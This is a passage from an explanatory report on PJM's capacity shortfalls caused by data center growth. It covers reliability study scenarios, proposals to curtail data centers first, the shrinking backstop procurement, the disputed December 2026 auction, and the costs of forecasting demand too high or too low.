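PJM also had reasons to expect a smaller gap in 2027/28 than the auction showed. According to Calpine Solutions, PJM expected peak demand to be lower than the forecast, thought some plants might cancel their retirement, and could count on winter-only plants that cannot take part in the annual auction.

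A hot summer can push demand more than 10,000 MW above the forecast, as it did in July 2026. PJM got through that peak without blackouts, but it had met its reserve target for that year.

### The Pennsylvania study

In a September 2026 study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, Synapse Energy Economics estimated the number of days per year on which PJM would be unable to serve all its customers. PJM's standard is 0.1 days per year, or one day in ten years.

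| Scenario | Assumptions | Expected days of shortage in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No New Data Centers | No more data centers open | Below 0.1 |
| Reference | PJM's 2026 forecast, no new policies, supply slowly improves | 0.59 |
| High Load and Low Supply | Even more data centers, few new plants | 13.20 |

The middle scenario is the most useful. Its rate of 0.59 is nearly six times PJM's limit and means a day with a shortage about every 20 months. In the same scenario, PJM misses its standard every year from 2027 through 2030. These figures count days, not people affected, so a brief power cut in one area counts as much as a long one across several states.

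The 13.20 figure got more attention, but it depends on the extreme assumption that data centers add more than 200,000 GWh of yearly demand between 2029 and 2030, which is more than Pennsylvania used in all of 2025. That is an increase of about 23 GW in average demand in a single year. PJM's forecast, which is probably too high for 2030, requires a little over 5 GW a year.

The comparison with the first scenario shows how much of the risk comes from data centers, so the middle estimate depends on the accuracy of PJM's forecast. If fewer data centers open by 2030 than PJM forecasts, and the supply of power plants is as Synapse expects, the risk will be lower than 0.59.

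### Cutting power to data centers first

One response is to let data centers connect but cut their power first in a shortage. Under PJM's January 2026 offer (PJM, 2026), large new customers could either bring their own new generation and get it connected faster, or connect without it and accept cuts when PJM would otherwise have to black out other customers.

PJM later named the second option Interim Resource Adequacy Service. Patel (2026) reports in *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* that, under PJM's August proposal, data centers without their own supply would have to use less before PJM called on the customers it already pays to cut back. PJM would set the size of the cut for each zone, and the states and local utilities would decide which customers had to make it, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*.

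If data centers were built faster than power plants, cutting power to data centers before homes would make errors in the forecast less dangerous for everyone else. The risk of losing power would also give data center owners a reason to pay for new plants.

FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). PJM's Market Monitor (2025) had wanted a stricter rule. It argued in a complaint to FERC that PJM should connect large data centers only when it has enough capacity and transmission to serve them reliably. That rule would protect other customers better, but it could delay data centers for years.

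### The backstop purchase

PJM also plans to buy new capacity outside its regular auctions, in what it calls a reliability backstop. Its rules require a backstop after three main auctions in a row fall more than one percentage point short of the reserve target, but the board decided not to wait for the third.

The size of the purchase has changed a great deal:

- In April 2026 PJM proposed about 14,900 MW, to serve large customers expected by the summer of 2029, Utility Dive reported.
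- In July PJM (2026) set the target equal to the shortfall in the 2028/29 auction, about 6,800 MW, minus any new supply that large customers arranged themselves.
- By early November the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, according to the Jefferies analysts cited by Howland.

The first cut came mostly from a change in what PJM was trying to buy, and the second from the utilities' lower forecasts for large customers. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, PJM had planned to start taking offers on 30 September, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed it.

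The delay may have saved customers money. Maryland's consumer advocate had warned that the purchase could leave customers with up to $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). If PJM had signed contracts for 6,800 MW in October, it might have learned within weeks that it needed less than a tenth of that. But the lower forecast could also be wrong, in which case PJM will have lost several months.

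### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

PJM scheduled its 2029/30 capacity auction for 9 December 2026. The auction uses a forecast peak of 171,916 MW, about 6,000 MW more than in the previous auction, according to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). The capacity requirement is 158,712 MW and the price cap is $337.83. In August, PJM (2026) described supply as tighter than for 2028/29, mainly because of the higher forecast.

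On 18 November, state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. The market monitor also asked for a delay. They argued that going ahead could needlessly cost customers billions of dollars and threaten reliability (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

PJM's board refused the following week. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that the date had been fixed since November 2024 and that a delay just before the auction would disrupt the market. She added that the cap protects customers and excluding data centers could leave PJM with too little capacity.

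On 27 November the advocates for Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked FERC for a separate auction for data centers, so that the companies building them would pay for the capacity they need. PJM replied on 30 November that such a "sweeping change" was too large for an emergency case, and that uncertainty about data centers is no different from the other uncertainties in its forecasts. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reported no decision from FERC as of 2 December, and the auction was still due to go ahead.

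PJM is right that it can't ignore data centers. Thousands of megawatts of them are already running, and someone has to buy capacity for them. A separate auction would deal with that problem, but PJM could hardly design one in two weeks.

Its claim about uncertainty is much weaker, because errors in forecasting ordinary demand matter far less and PJM has almost no record of how many planned data centers get built.

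The auction is also awkwardly timed, because it uses the January 2026 forecast even though utilities have since lowered their figures and PJM will publish a new forecast in January 2027. The same thing happened a year earlier, when PJM cut its forecast a month after the auction. Delaying the auction by two or three months would have let PJM use the new forecast and still left more than two years before the delivery year.

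But a newer forecast might not lower the bill, because even a cut large enough to eliminate the shortfall could leave the price at the cap. The advocates' larger request, to separate data centers from everyone else, would help households much more than a modest correction to the forecast.

In November the utility company Exelon asked FERC to order a more lasting change, a "prompt" auction held shortly before the delivery year (Howland 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). PJM would then need to forecast data centers only a short time ahead, which it can do fairly well. But developers would no longer know the price of capacity years in advance, and knowing it early is meant to help them decide whether to build.

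### Forecasting too much or too little

PJM can correct some overestimates. If the forecast falls after the main auction, PJM can sell back capacity it no longer needs in the smaller auctions that follow, as P3 (2026), a trade group for power plant owners, points out. But after an auction that fell 6,600 MW short, the forecast would have to drop a long way before PJM had anything to sell back.

The cost of an overestimate depends on how tight the market is. Buying 1,000 MW of unneeded capacity costs about $119 million a year at $325 per megawatt-day. If the extra demand also raises the price for everyone, the cost can be billions of dollars. But when the price is already at the cap and PJM is buying nearly all the capacity on offer, a slightly higher forecast adds almost nothing to that year's bill.

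Transmission lines are harder to undo because PJM plans them from its forecast for five years ahead, and customers pay for them over decades. Suppose a new line costs $100 million a year and PJM expects data centers to pay $60 million of it. If the data centers never open, the other customers pay the full $100 million instead of $40 million, for a line they may not need. Requiring data centers to pay a minimum charge even if they use no power would shift that risk back to them.

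If the forecast is too low, the region will lack lines and plants that take years to build. Late transmission projects have already reduced how much power the Dominion zone and parts of the Mid-Atlantic can import. For 2029/30, PJM expects that neither the Dominion nor the Commonwealth Edison zone could import all the capacity it would need in some emergencies.

Long construction times are a good reason to plan some spare capacity, but a weaker reason to make households pay for it. A data center company knows far more about its own plans than PJM does. If it had to pay for capacity and lines whether or not it used them, it would have a good reason to request only what it needed.
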